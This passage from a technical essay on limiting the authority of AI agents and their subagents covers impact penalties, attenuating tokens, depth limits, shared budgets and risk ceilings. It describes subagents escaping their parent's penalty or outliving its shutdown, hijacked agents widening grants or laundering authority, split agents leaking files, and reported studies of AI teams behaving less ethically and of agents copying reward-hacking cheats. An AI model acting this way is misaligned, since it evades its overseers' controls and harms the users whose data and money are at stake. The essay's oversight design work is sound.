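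Later work partly combines the two approaches. The low-impact utility in Nayebi's framework is a form of AUP, and the 2026 version of the paper uses the stepwise inaction baseline. It suggests auxiliary rewards that track whether something other than the agent could still press the off switch and whether the agent's values remain unchanged. Nayebi's subagents inherit this penalty, but an exact copy may not be enough. Armstrong pointed out in the comments on *Appendix* that the escaping subagent can have exactly the same goal as its parent, including the penalty, because the copied penalty still refers to the parent's power, so each copy has to refer to the subagent that inherits it.

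*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents by replacing the Qᵢ with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. An overseer could score a proposal to create a subagent by comparing the subagent's grant with the parent's.

### What counts as a subagent

Armstrong objects to the obvious repair to AUP, adding the subagent's power to the parent's, because computing the penalty would first require identifying the subagent and working out what it "could" do. Suppose the parent sets a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south, because its momentum fixes its path. But a subagent with a hard-wired program can't choose to go south either, because the program fixes its path.

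A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* considered removing the comparison with inaction, so that the parent would be penalized for anything in the world that made the auxiliary goal easier to reach. The parent would then have a reason to stop humans from getting too good at reaching that goal, since the formula treats humans and subagents the same way. The commenter thought a robust measure would need some notion of responsibility, and gave the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase, where their blame depends partly on his age. Turner replied that responsibility was a red herring and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

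Nayebi avoids the problem by modeling the creation of a subagent as a separate action, which takes the subagent's code, weights or prompt as input, and by including a list of all active subagents in the state of the world. This fits a system in which agents can start other agents only through one function, but not one in which an agent can write a script and leave it running.

The distinction matters less for a limit on authority. The boulder can hit only what the parent could have hit by pushing it, so the damage falls within the parent's authority. The object-capability limit on new programs also applies whether or not they count as agents. Stopping what the parent started is a separate problem, because the boulder keeps rolling after the parent has shut down, and the script keeps running unless the system has a record of it or cuts off its access.

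## Whether a subagent should have strictly less or merely no more

Designers who agree that authority should never grow along a delegation chain disagree about whether it has to shrink. A 2026 O'Reilly article argues that a subagent should get strictly fewer permissions than its parent. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) applies this rule to signed receipts that list the actions an agent may take. A subagent's receipt must cover fewer actions than its parent's, and the system must reject one that covers exactly the same actions in different words.

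*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) allows a subagent's token to be identical to its parent's or narrower. Niyikiza advises against issuing an identical token, since it does nothing to further least authority, but the token is still valid.

A third position is that a subagent may have rights its parent lacks, provided they come from somewhere else. In AEGIS's *Delegation and Principal Chains* (2026), a draft specification for managing agents' identities and access, a coordinator at a security centre may query network records and escalate alerts. It gives a forensics agent the right to query records about one machine. The system that governs both agents also directly grants the forensics agent the right to run deep scans, which the coordinator can neither run nor authorise.

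The strict proposals aren't fully consistent with their own rule. Nelson's steps for verifying a receipt test only whether the subagent's actions fall within the parent's, so a verifier that followed them would accept a receipt equal to the parent's, which the rule for issuing receipts forbids. In the O'Reilly article's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs permission to move money, so it has a permission that the agent above it lacks.

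### What a strict reduction buys

Suppose the root has n separate permissions and no agent gains any later. Let P(aₖ) be the permissions of the agent k generations below the root. Under the strict version, each step removes at least one permission, so

|P(aₖ)| ≤ n − k.

A set can't have fewer than zero members, so there can be at most n generations below the root, and if there are n, the last has no permissions. The employee's agent may read customer files, read the web and send mail, so it could have three generations below it, of which only two could do anything. If the rule let a subagent have the same permissions as its parent, the chain could continue forever.

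The strict version also forbids exact copies, so an agent that expected a shutdown couldn't leave behind a subagent with all its permissions. But it could leave one that lacked only a trivial permission. If reading each customer record counts as a separate permission, an agent that may read 10,000 records can give a subagent permission to read 9,999, and the chain of subagents could run to 10,000 generations. The rule also gives designers a reason to give the root agent permissions it doesn't need, so that each agent has one to withhold from its subagents.

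A chain of subagents can continue forever even if each has strictly less authority than its parent. If a parent may read every file whose name begins with "a", its subagent could get the files whose names begin with "aa", the next agent those with "aaa", and so on. Nelson's comparison expands every pattern into a list of concrete actions, which is possible only if the list is finite. Niyikiza compares the patterns themselves, because a tool usually has infinitely many possible inputs.

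Budgets have the same problem. If the first agent has $100 and each agent passes on half its money, about ten cents remain after ten halvings, and the amount never reaches zero. If budgets were in whole cents, the halving would eventually end, but each agent could instead keep one cent and pass on the rest, which would allow 10,000 generations. A timeout that halves at each step, as EffGen's does by default, never reaches zero either.

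An agent's right to stop every agent below it also shrinks at each step down the chain, but this doesn't limit the chain's length, because every agent above a new agent gains the right to stop it. The bound of n generations holds only when the set of rights is finite and fixed from the start.

### Counting generations

A whole number that must fall with each delegation ends the chain, because it can fall only so many times before it reaches zero. *DelegateGuard* uses such a number as its depth limit, which is the only part of a grant it requires to shrink. An agent whose limit is zero can't delegate.

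*Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026) mixes strict and non-strict versions of the rule. A subagent must have strictly fewer permitted actions than its parent, but its budget may equal whatever the parent has left. Its depth number must be at least one less than its parent's. For tools, the draft requires a "subset" in one place and a "strict subset" in another, so two programmers could both follow it and build different systems, one that lets a subagent have all of its parent's tools and one that doesn't.

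Niyikiza counts upwards instead. The depth d rises by exactly one at each step towards a ceiling m, which agents may lower but never raise. If r = m − d is the number of generations still allowed, the subagent's number is

r′ ≤ m − (d + 1) = r − 1.

So *DelegateGuard* and Niyikiza's design impose nearly the same condition, although *DelegateGuard* describes every delegation as a strict reduction and Niyikiza's allows equality. They differ mainly in whether they count the remaining depth as part of an agent's authority.

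| Design | Rights a parent may pass on | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson | strictly fewer than its own | fixed limit, 3 by default |
| Sato | strictly fewer actions; unclear for tools | must fall by at least 1 |
| *DelegateGuard* | up to all its own | must fall by at least 1 |
| Niyikiza | up to all its own | rises by 1 towards a ceiling |
| AEGIS | up to all its own; other grants may add more | published limit |

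(Nelson describes the default limit as three hand-offs between agents. But the user's own receipt has depth 0, and the rule rejects any receipt at depth 3 or more, which leaves two.)

Niyikiza's reason for a ceiling is that each step requires the user to trust one more agent's key, software and behaviour. A short chain also helps with shutdown if each agent has to pass a stop order to its own subagents, because the order can get lost in fewer places.

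However, a depth counter doesn't limit the number of agents. With a depth of 3 and ten subagents per agent, there could be 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents below the root, so AEGIS also limits how quickly agents may create others. The counter also doesn't limit what an individual agent can do, since the last agent in the chain may have every permission the root has except the right to create more agents.

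Allowing subagents equal permissions and using a depth counter therefore ends the chain more reliably than requiring strictly fewer permissions. The remaining argument for the strict rule is that it makes designers think about what a subagent can do without. It does this poorly, because removing any permission, however unimportant, satisfies the rule.

### A chain in which trust runs out

Research on self-improving AI contains a similar chain with no planned end. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same principle, but it can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it has to argue that the successor will act only on a proof and that whatever the successor proves is true.

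Let T be the system of axioms in which the parent reasons, and T′ the successor's system. For a statement φ, such as "this action serves the goal", the parent needs

T ⊢ □_T′ φ → φ.

This means T proves "if T′ proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem limits this trust when the two systems are the same. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. The parent could therefore trust its successor's proofs only for statements it could prove without the successor, and it would have to check every action in advance.

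The parent can trust a successor that reasons in a suitably weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus the assumption that everything Tₖ proves is true. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, and so on down to T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor that also uses T₀.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to keep the chain going. In one, the number of remaining steps of trust is a parameter with no fixed value, so every agent can use the same system and none is the last. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

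Another way around the obstacle is to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that maximise expected utility. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times.

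The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If results depend only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it reaches its decisions, it can't gain anything by modifying itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, so it never has to trust a later one. Another theorem covers an agent that makes each choice separately, knowing the rule it will use later but not what it will choose. This theorem needs a strong assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. It also allows each modification to change only one future choice. They call their results sketches, and the results cover self-modification, not separate subagents with their own permissions.

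The Löbian obstacle gives no reason to prefer strictly decreasing authority. Each agent in the Löbian chain proves things in a weaker system than its parent does, but the strength of that system doesn't determine the agent's permissions. An agent that reasons in T₀ could have every permission its parent has. A program can compare two lists of permissions without either agent trusting the other's proofs, and the comparison works just as well when the lists are equal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted the chain to continue, while a designer who sets a depth limit wants it to end.

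### When the rule blocks useful work

Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that limits on delegation often make systems less secure. Suppose someone has permission to query and update a database but has reached the maximum delegation depth. They want to run a query with a program they only half trust. It would be safe to give the program permission only to query, but the depth limit forbids any further grant. They may then share their own credential, which also lets the program update the database. The logs can no longer show which of them did what. If the system prevents them from sharing the credential, they can still forward the program's requests under their own name.

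The subset rule would have allowed the safe grant in this example. The depth counter, which guarantees that the chain ends, blocked it even though it would have reduced authority. Even without a counter, a strict rule would stop an agent that may only query the database from giving that permission to a helper, because the only smaller set of permissions is the empty one. A rule that allows equality would permit that grant.

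The right depth limit also depends on details that the person setting it may not know. Karp describes a limit of 3 that suits everyone until a company adds a security step that needs one more delegation. Niyikiza leaves the number to each deployment because large swarms of agents may need much deeper chains.

Karp would replace the block with a request not to delegate. People who break the policy would give a reason, and whoever runs the system could use the logs to improve it. This relies on most people wanting to follow the policy unless it stops them doing their jobs, so it would not restrain a hijacked agent. A more cautious compromise is to keep the limit but make it quick to ask a person for a new grant of authority. Nelson's protocol requires something like this, since a chain that reaches the limit can continue only from a new receipt signed by the user.

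The rule is harder to apply to specialist agents. The bookkeeping agent should not be able to move money itself, but it can't do its job unless the banking agent can. If an agent could give a subagent only the permissions it held itself, the bookkeeping agent would need banking permissions just to pass them on. The rule would then leave more agents with dangerous permissions.

Niyikiza's design partly solves this by separating the right to use a tool from the right to grant its use. The bookkeeping agent could have a "delegation token" for payments, which would not let it make a payment but would let it create an "execution token" that lets the banking agent make one. The subset rule still holds for the tools that each token lists. However, the bookkeeping agent can cause payments, so it has the authority without the permission. If an attacker hijacked it, it could issue an execution token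 to an agent of the attacker's choice. The hijacked agent might also issue one to itself, because the rules for creating tokens require the new token to use a different key but don't by themselves require a different agent.

### Whether outside grants empty the rule

The usual reply to the specialist problem is that the rule covers only the authority a parent passes on. The banking agent gets its banking permission from the bank or the employee, so the bookkeeping agent has not granted a permission it lacks. Even Nelson's strict protocol has an exception of this kind, a "micro-receipt" that covers a single action outside the original receipt.

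The obvious worry is that this leaves nothing of the rule. Let D(c) be the permissions that subagent c gets from its parent p, and I(c) those it gets from an independent authority. Then

P(c) = D(c) ∪ I(c), with D(c) ⊆ P(p).

Nothing here limits I(c), so c could have any permissions. The parent's permissions therefore set no upper limit on its subagent's.

A weaker bound survives. By the same induction as before, the permissions of the last agent in a chain satisfy

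P(aₙ) ⊆ P(a₀) ∪ I(a₁) ∪ … ∪ I(aₙ).

Every permission in the chain therefore comes either from the root or from an outside grant that someone can look up, and agents still can't create permissions for one another. This bound is quite useful when a person approves a few narrow outside grants. But if the system automatically gives every "researcher" or "banker" broad permissions, a parent can choose its subagents' permissions by choosing their roles, and the rule restricts very little.

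The bound also covers only permissions, and permissions from two sources can be more dangerous together than apart. AEGIS describes a coordinator that gives a forensics agent the right to query one machine's records, while an independent grant lets the agent send data to internal services. If one of those services forwards data outside the company, the agent can leak the records, although neither grant was meant to allow this. AEGIS calls this the most important failure in delegation and requires the system to evaluate combined actions as a whole.

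A parent can also exploit a subagent's outside grants on purpose. If the parent lacks a permission, it can ask an agent that has it to act on its behalf. AEGIS calls this "authority laundering" and suggests denying any action that traces back to an agent without the relevant authority. But the bookkeeping agent does the same thing when it asks the banking agent to pay a bill, so a policy based only on permissions would block both. To tell them apart, the system has to record what each agent may ask others to do. For example, the bookkeeping agent might have the right to request payment of one approved invoice, and the banking agent would refuse any other request from it.

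A micro-receipt is narrow enough for this, since it covers one action and refers back to the original receipt. The user has to approve each action, though. AEGIS's direct grants require less human attention, but an agent may keep them across many tasks, including ones nobody intended them for.

Outside grants weaken the rule most at shutdown. Under AEGIS, revoking the coordinator's authority also revokes, by default, everything derived from it. The forensics agent therefore loses access to the network records, but it keeps its permission to run deep scans, which didn't come from the coordinator. It can go on scanning after its parent has lost all authority, which the continuous rule would forbid. A designer could prevent this by tying each outside grant to a task and ending the grant when the delegation for that task ends. The independent authority would still decide what the subagent may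 do, but stopping the parent would also stop the subagent's work on that task.

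## Whether many limited subagents can exceed their parent together

Even without outside grants of authority, subagents that each stay within their parent's limits can together exceed them. The checks described so far don't detect this because they compare only one subagent at a time with its parent.

### Budgets that add up to too much

Suppose the employee's agent has $100 and has spent nothing. It creates three subagents and gives each $60. Each grant passes the comparison, because 60 is less than 100, but the parent has now authorised $180 of spending. If every subagent also created three subagents and gave each 60% of its own budget, the third generation would have $583 in total. The induction for single chains still holds, since no agent has more than $100.

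If the permission sets of two subagents, A(c₁) and A(c₂), are both subsets of their parent's set A(p), their union is too, so together the subagents hold no permission the parent lacks. But budgets add, so if each subagent's budget can be as large as the parent's budget b, their combined budget can be as much as 2b.

The repair is the summed-budget rule that Sharma and Shah attach to their comparison of grants. Let b(x) be the budget of agent x and s(x) the amount x spends itself. For every parent p, the system requires

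s(p) + Σ b(c) ≤ b(p),

where the sum runs over p's subagents. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the whole tree then spends no more than the root's budget. An agent without subagents spends at most its own budget. If each subagent and everything below it spend at most b(c), then p and everything below it spend at most s(p) + Σ b(c), which is at most b(p). Repeating this step up the tree gives the result for the root. The paper applies the rule to six kinds of resource at once and charges retries to the same budget. A program can also check a planned tree before any model runs.

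Sharma and Shah require the accounting to be atomic, meaning the system checks the balance and deducts the grant in a single step. Otherwise, two requests for $60 could arrive together and both pass, because the account would still hold $100 at each check.

Late results cause a different problem. Say the parent gives a subagent $60 of its $100 to buy a market report. The subagent doesn't answer in time, so the parent takes the $60 back and gives it to a second subagent, which buys the report. Then the first subagent's purchase also goes through. The allocations never added up to more than $100, but the agents have spent $120. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this failure and proposes that outside actions count against the budget while their outcome is uncertain. The parent then could not reuse the $60 until it had confirmed that the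 first purchase failed. The paper also covers agents that take work from two parents. Such an agent can't simply add the two budgets, because both may come from the same $100.

### Rights that many agents can hold at once

Money, paid requests and computing time are divisible, so whatever one subagent uses is unavailable to the others. Deadlines and permission to read a file are copyable. If a parent gives ten subagents permission to read a file, the parent and all ten can read the whole file. Their permissions don't add up to a total that could be compared with the parent's.

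Copying a read permission to several subagents gives an attacker more targets, even though the group can't read anything the parent couldn't. If each subagent has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked, the chance that at least one of ten is hijacked is about 10%.

A system can limit a copyable right by counting how much agents use it. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that uses one shared ledger to count the facts a database discloses to a root agent and all its descendants. With a limit of 100 facts, ten subagents can collect at most 100 different facts between them. If two agents ask for the same fact, the ledger counts it once. The limit applies only within one tree, so a second root agent working for the same person gets a new ledger. A person also has to approve every grant to a subagent, so an agent can't delegate to subagents by itself.

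### Two permitted actions that leak a file

Suppose the employee's agent is allowed to read confidential customer files and post to the web. To prevent leaks, the system has a rule that an agent can't post after it has read a confidential file. The parent creates one subagent that can only read the files and another that can only post. The first sends the second a summary of the files, and the second posts it. Neither subagent has broken the rule, because no single agent both read a file and posted.

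Each subagent has strictly fewer permissions than the parent, yet together they caused a leak that the parent could not cause alone. The subset condition does not detect this. Because the parent may create subagents, it always had the authority to cause the leak by creating this pair. The mistake was to apply the information-flow rule to each agent separately.

Telling the subagent that reads the files to keep them secret would help only somewhat. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which language models leaked private information about 40% of the time when summarising meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. Among other controls, they recommend giving agents placeholders instead of the real data. A trusted program then fills in each value only if the recipient is allowed to see it.

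*Bounded Agents* applies its rule to the whole session instead. Each agent's scope lists the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, along with a set X of pairs of actions that must not both occur in the session. Delegation narrows the permissions and adds any new prohibitions to the parent's, so a subagent keeps every prohibition its parent had. For example, if X contains the pair "read confidential data" and "post externally", and one agent reads confidential data, the system records that action and then refuses another agent's attempt to post externally.

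The paper proves that agents can't produce a forbidden outcome if every way of producing it requires both actions of some pair in X. Whichever of the two actions comes second, the system finds the first already in the session's history and refuses. This depends on two conditions:

- The system must decide on one request at a time. Otherwise the reader and the poster could both get approval before either action appeared in the history.
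- X must be complete. In one benchmark, leaving out a single pair raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 0% to 39.9%.

Some leaks take three steps, such as reading a file, writing its contents somewhere else and sending them from there, so the design also bans certain longer sequences. It doesn't stop a reader in one session from passing data to a poster in another, because each session has its own history. The ban on pairs also blocks some harmless posts, since once the reader has opened a confidential file, the poster can't publish even an unrelated notice. Labels that follow the data from agent to agent, like those in *DelegateGuard*, could allow the notice.

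The design also limits cumulative effects through six ceilings, which cover delegation depth, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, computing cost, the combination of actions across domains, and "blast radius", a measure of possible damage. Each resource has a blast score between 0 and 1. In the paper's illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a customer's personal record 0.72. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score fits within what remains of the agent's blast-radius ceiling.

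*Bounded Agents* proves that the set of resources within reach never grows along a chain if each subagent starts with its parent's past consumption counted against it. But the theorem does not cover siblings. By default, a subagent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. If the parent has a ceiling of 1 and has used none of it, three subagents can each have a ceiling of 0.7. If each uses one team document, which counts as 0.4, together they consume 1.2. This exceeds the parent's ceiling, although no subagent has exceeded its own. Counting consumption across the whole session would prevent this, but the theorem does not require it.

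### A limit on risk across the whole tree

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) treats the probability of a catastrophe as a budget that the whole tree shares. Before the task starts, someone defines the catastrophe and chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that any agent in the tree causes it. Subagents begin in a sandbox where outside controls make the catastrophe impossible, so creating them uses none of this budget. When an agent requests an action that could cause the catastrophe, a separate program called the governor sets an upper limit aᵢ on the probability that it will. The governor deducts aᵢ from what remains of δ, or refuses the request if less than aᵢ remains.

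Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes the catastrophe. If every aᵢ is valid given everything the governor knew when it approved the action, then

P(any Hᵢ occurs) ≤ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) ≤ E[Σᵢ aᵢ] ≤ δ.

The first step holds because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is true even if the events aren't independent, so the guarantee holds when one faulty tool makes many agents fail together. It also holds however large the tree grows. With δ at 5% and a charge of 1% per action, the tree can take five risky actions, whether one subagent takes all five or five of 500 subagents take one each. As in the summed-budget rule for money, a parent may pass part of its risk budget to its subagents, but its own charges and their shares can't add up to more than it had.

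Setting aᵢ is difficult. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and the other half each cause the catastrophe with probability 2%. A monitor that rates every action at 1% is right on average. But if the parent tends to forward the dangerous proposals, many approved actions will carry a 2% risk, and five of those could use up twice the budget. In the earlier example, a valid limit for the poster's request would have to account for what the reader had read and sent. Wang assumes valid limits without showing how to produce them, so the theorem reduces the problem of judging a group to that of judging each action in context, which remains unsolved.

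Wang also calculated what happens without a shared budget. In this model, each agent with authority passes it to some number of subagents and has an independent 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe.

| Average number of subagents that receive authority from each agent | Chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the tree |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% |
| 1 | 9.68% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% |

If each agent creates an average of 1.4 subagents, making every agent 500 times safer reduces the chance of an accident somewhere in the tree only to 51.10%. That is the probability that the tree grows forever, and in an endless tree even a very rare accident eventually happens. Limiting the tree's depth prevents endless growth, but a finite tree can still be too risky.

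The same threshold applies to systems that approve each new agent separately. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) considers agents that create copies with the same tools, which the never-increasing rule permits. If each agent asks for ten copies and the approver refuses 85% of the requests, each agent still creates 1.5 copies on average, and the population can grow without limit. With an average of two copies, the population reached 100,000 agents 90% of the time. Capping total activations at 4,096 stopped this in every trial.

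Deducting from the risk budget for risky actions instead of for new agents also leaves more room for useful work. Wang simulated 200,000 tasks in which a parent with a 5% risk budget created several candidate agents and activated the one that looked best. When every candidate used 1% of risk, the parent could create only five. When only the activated candidate did, creating 14 worked best, and the average net score rose from 0.697 to 0.737. The simulation involved no language models, and Wang does not present the results as estimates of deployed agents' safety.

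### How groups behave when permissions stay the same

Budgets and bans limit what a group of agents can do, but its behaviour also depends on how the agents divide the work and what they see one another do. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to test the assembled system, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct. In ten tasks, the agents wrote consulting proposals, for example to raise a regional bank's profits. In the other two, they built software, either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

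With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing more tasks, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who compared 74 proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical constraints that they didn't write into a task tended to disappear. Second, in the consulting teams, other agents ignored those that raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. With the newer Opus 4.5, however, the ethics gap nearly vanished in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap.

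A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence that permissions alone don't explain the result. It repeated the software tasks with five Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times. Each team had one manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, the software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but the data made it impossible to do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

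Teams running Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent with the same model, while the gap for Sonnet 4.6 was about 1 point. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted how a team would behave on another task.

Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours. Peer review did not reliably help. The most helpful changes were making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety specification, which together raised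 the average team's score by 32 points.

The safety lead's instructions said that it could change any file, but every coder already had tools for editing files in the shared workspace. The change was in responsibility, and the tools stayed the same. (The coders also had editing tools that their manager lacked, so the team would have failed a simple comparison of tools.)

Neither study tested whether narrower permissions make teams safer or less safe. If each coder could edit only its own part of the software, a careless or hijacked coder could do less damage, but a careful one could not fix a dangerous fault elsewhere. A safety lead would then need broader permissions than the other coders to fix such faults.

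Bad conduct can also spread between agents that have identical tools. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one wrong test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Each agent had its own copy of the files and the same five tools.

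When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting the cheat was only partly effective. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the result depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

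Access to teammates' work is a copyable right that looks harmless when a program compares grants, but in these experiments it changed how agents used their other permissions. Vaid did not vary the agents' tools or let them create subagents, so the experiments don't show whether narrower grants would slow the spread. They do suggest controlling what enters the shared record, and Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Correcting the record afterwards helped less. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

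## How a chain of delegation can be checked

When a subagent asks to use a tool, the enforcement point, a program outside the agents that guards the tool, has to check whether each grant in the subagent's delegation chain gave no more authority than the one before it. Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens offer a detailed method for this. Each token is a signed record of the tools its holder may use, the values it may pass to them, and the time the grant ends. The enforcement point can check a whole chain of tokens without contacting another machine. Niyikiza submitted the method as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, but it is not a standard.

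### Where the method comes from

The idea of a signed token that its holder can narrow comes from macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A service creates a macaroon from an identifier and a secret key K. It computes a code s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), where HMAC is a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. To add a restriction c₁, such as "only until noon", the holder computes

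s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

and passes on the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way. It can't remove c₁, because that would mean recovering s₀ from s₁. The service knows K, so it can recompute every code and test each restriction.

The IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) notes that every program that verifies macaroons must hold the key that creates them. An attacker who broke into one enforcement point could therefore create new macaroons with no restrictions. Niyikiza's tokens use public-key signatures instead. An agent signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

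### One valid grant and one invalid grant

Suppose the company's authorization server issues a token to the employee's agent, which creates a token for its price researcher. A malicious web page later hijacks the researcher, which creates a token for a helper and adds access to customer files.

| | Employee's agent | Price researcher (valid) | Helper (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed the token | company's server | employee's agent | price researcher |
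| Tools | read customer files, fetch pages, send mail | fetch pages | fetch pages, read customer files |
| Pages | any | three competitors' price pages | the same three |
| Expires | minute 60 | minute 25 | minute 25 |
| Depth (ceiling 3) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In simplified form, the enforcement point does the following:

1. It verifies the first token's signature with the server's public key, the only key it has to trust in advance. It also checks that this token has depth 0 and has not expired.
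2. It verifies each later token's signature with the public key named in the token before it.
3. It checks that each later token contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its parent token.
4. It checks that the depth rises by exactly one at each step and stays within the ceiling, and that no token expires later than its parent.
5. It checks that every tool in a token also appears in the parent token, with limits at least as strict.
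6. It checks that the last token allows the requested tool and the values in the request.
7. It verifies that the requesting agent has signed this particular request, including the time, with the private key that belongs to the last token.

If any step fails, the enforcement point refuses the request. The researcher's chain passes when the researcher requests one of the three pages. The helper's chain passes the first four steps, since the researcher signed the token, but fails the fifth because the researcher has no access to customer files. That failure also prevents the helper from using this chain to fetch a page.

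The hash matters when one agent holds several tokens under the same key. If the employee's agent also had a token for a billing audit, then without the hash the researcher could attach its own token to that chain. The researcher's requests would then be logged as part of the audit.

Signing requests protects against token theft. Tokens pass through prompts, tool results and messages, where other programs can copy them, but a copied token is useless without the private key. Someone who copied a signed request could still repeat it for about a minute, because the enforcement point allows for clocks that differ by up to 30 seconds. Fetching a page twice does little harm, but for payments and other actions with side effects, the draft requires the enforcement point to record each request and reject repeats.

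Neil (2026), a reviewer on the mailing list where Niyikiza announced the draft, objected that creating a narrower token leaves the parent token valid. A subagent might send the root's token back to the parent and claim it as its own. The last step prevents the subagent from using that token with a tool, but doesn't protect an agent that accepts a token in a message as proof of authority.

The June 2026 version also drops the March version's separate tokens for delegation and execution. An agent that can grant use of a payment tool can therefore use the tool itself, so the design no longer solves the bookkeeping agent's problem.

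### Why the comparison needs an order on scopes

Let C(T) be the set of all calls that token T allows, where a call is a tool together with the values passed to it. The check should establish that

C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

A program has to compare these sets by their descriptions, so it needs an order on the descriptions. Limit c is within limit p, written c ⊑ p, if every value that satisfies c also satisfies p. The order is partial because, for example, neither permission to read case 123 nor permission to read case 124 includes the other. It is also transitive, so a program can check the whole chain by comparing each token with its parent.

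For simple limits, a list of allowed values must be a subset of the parent's list, and a numerical range must lie inside the parent's range. A list of exclusions must contain everything on the parent's list. If the parent may write to anyone except two customers, a token that excludes only one of them has a shorter list but allows more.

The parent's token may also limit which arguments a tool accepts. If the token allows only a recipient, a subject and a text for the mail tool, the enforcement point refuses any request with a blind-copy address, and a subagent's token can't allow one.

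Suppose the parent may "read support records" and tries to let a subagent "read case 123". A program that compares the words would reject this grant, which may be valid, because the two permissions share only the word "read". That error is safe because it gives the subagent no extra authority. A program that accepts any longer text beginning with the parent's text makes a dangerous error. It would let a parent that may only "read case 12" grant "read case 123", which is a different case.

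The March version's example of a folder limit contains this mistake. It says a path "must begin with" the permitted folder, which, read literally, would let a grant for `/support` cover `/support-payroll`. The June version requires the path to be the permitted folder itself or lie beneath it.

The March version also described an attack on limits written as logical expressions. The parent's limit is `amount < 10000`, and the attacker writes

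`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`.

The new text begins with the old limit, so a naive comparison accepts it. But "and" (`&&`) takes precedence over "or" (`||`), so the expression allows any amount below 1,000,000. The March version countered this with strict rules about brackets. The June version removes expressions and text patterns from the core design and lets others add them only with a sound comparison procedure. Such a procedure may reject some narrower grants, but it must never accept a wider one. Niyikiza reports that an automated search found no counterexamples to the comparison rules with up to eight limits and eight values. This is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the rules hold for larger cases.

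Comparing the text of two permissions can't show whether case 123 is a support record, because that depends on the company's database. The case might belong to the legal department. It might also contain a payment history that support staff can't see, which would make "read case 123" wider than "read support records" in one respect. The answer can also change if someone moves the case after the parent grants the permission.

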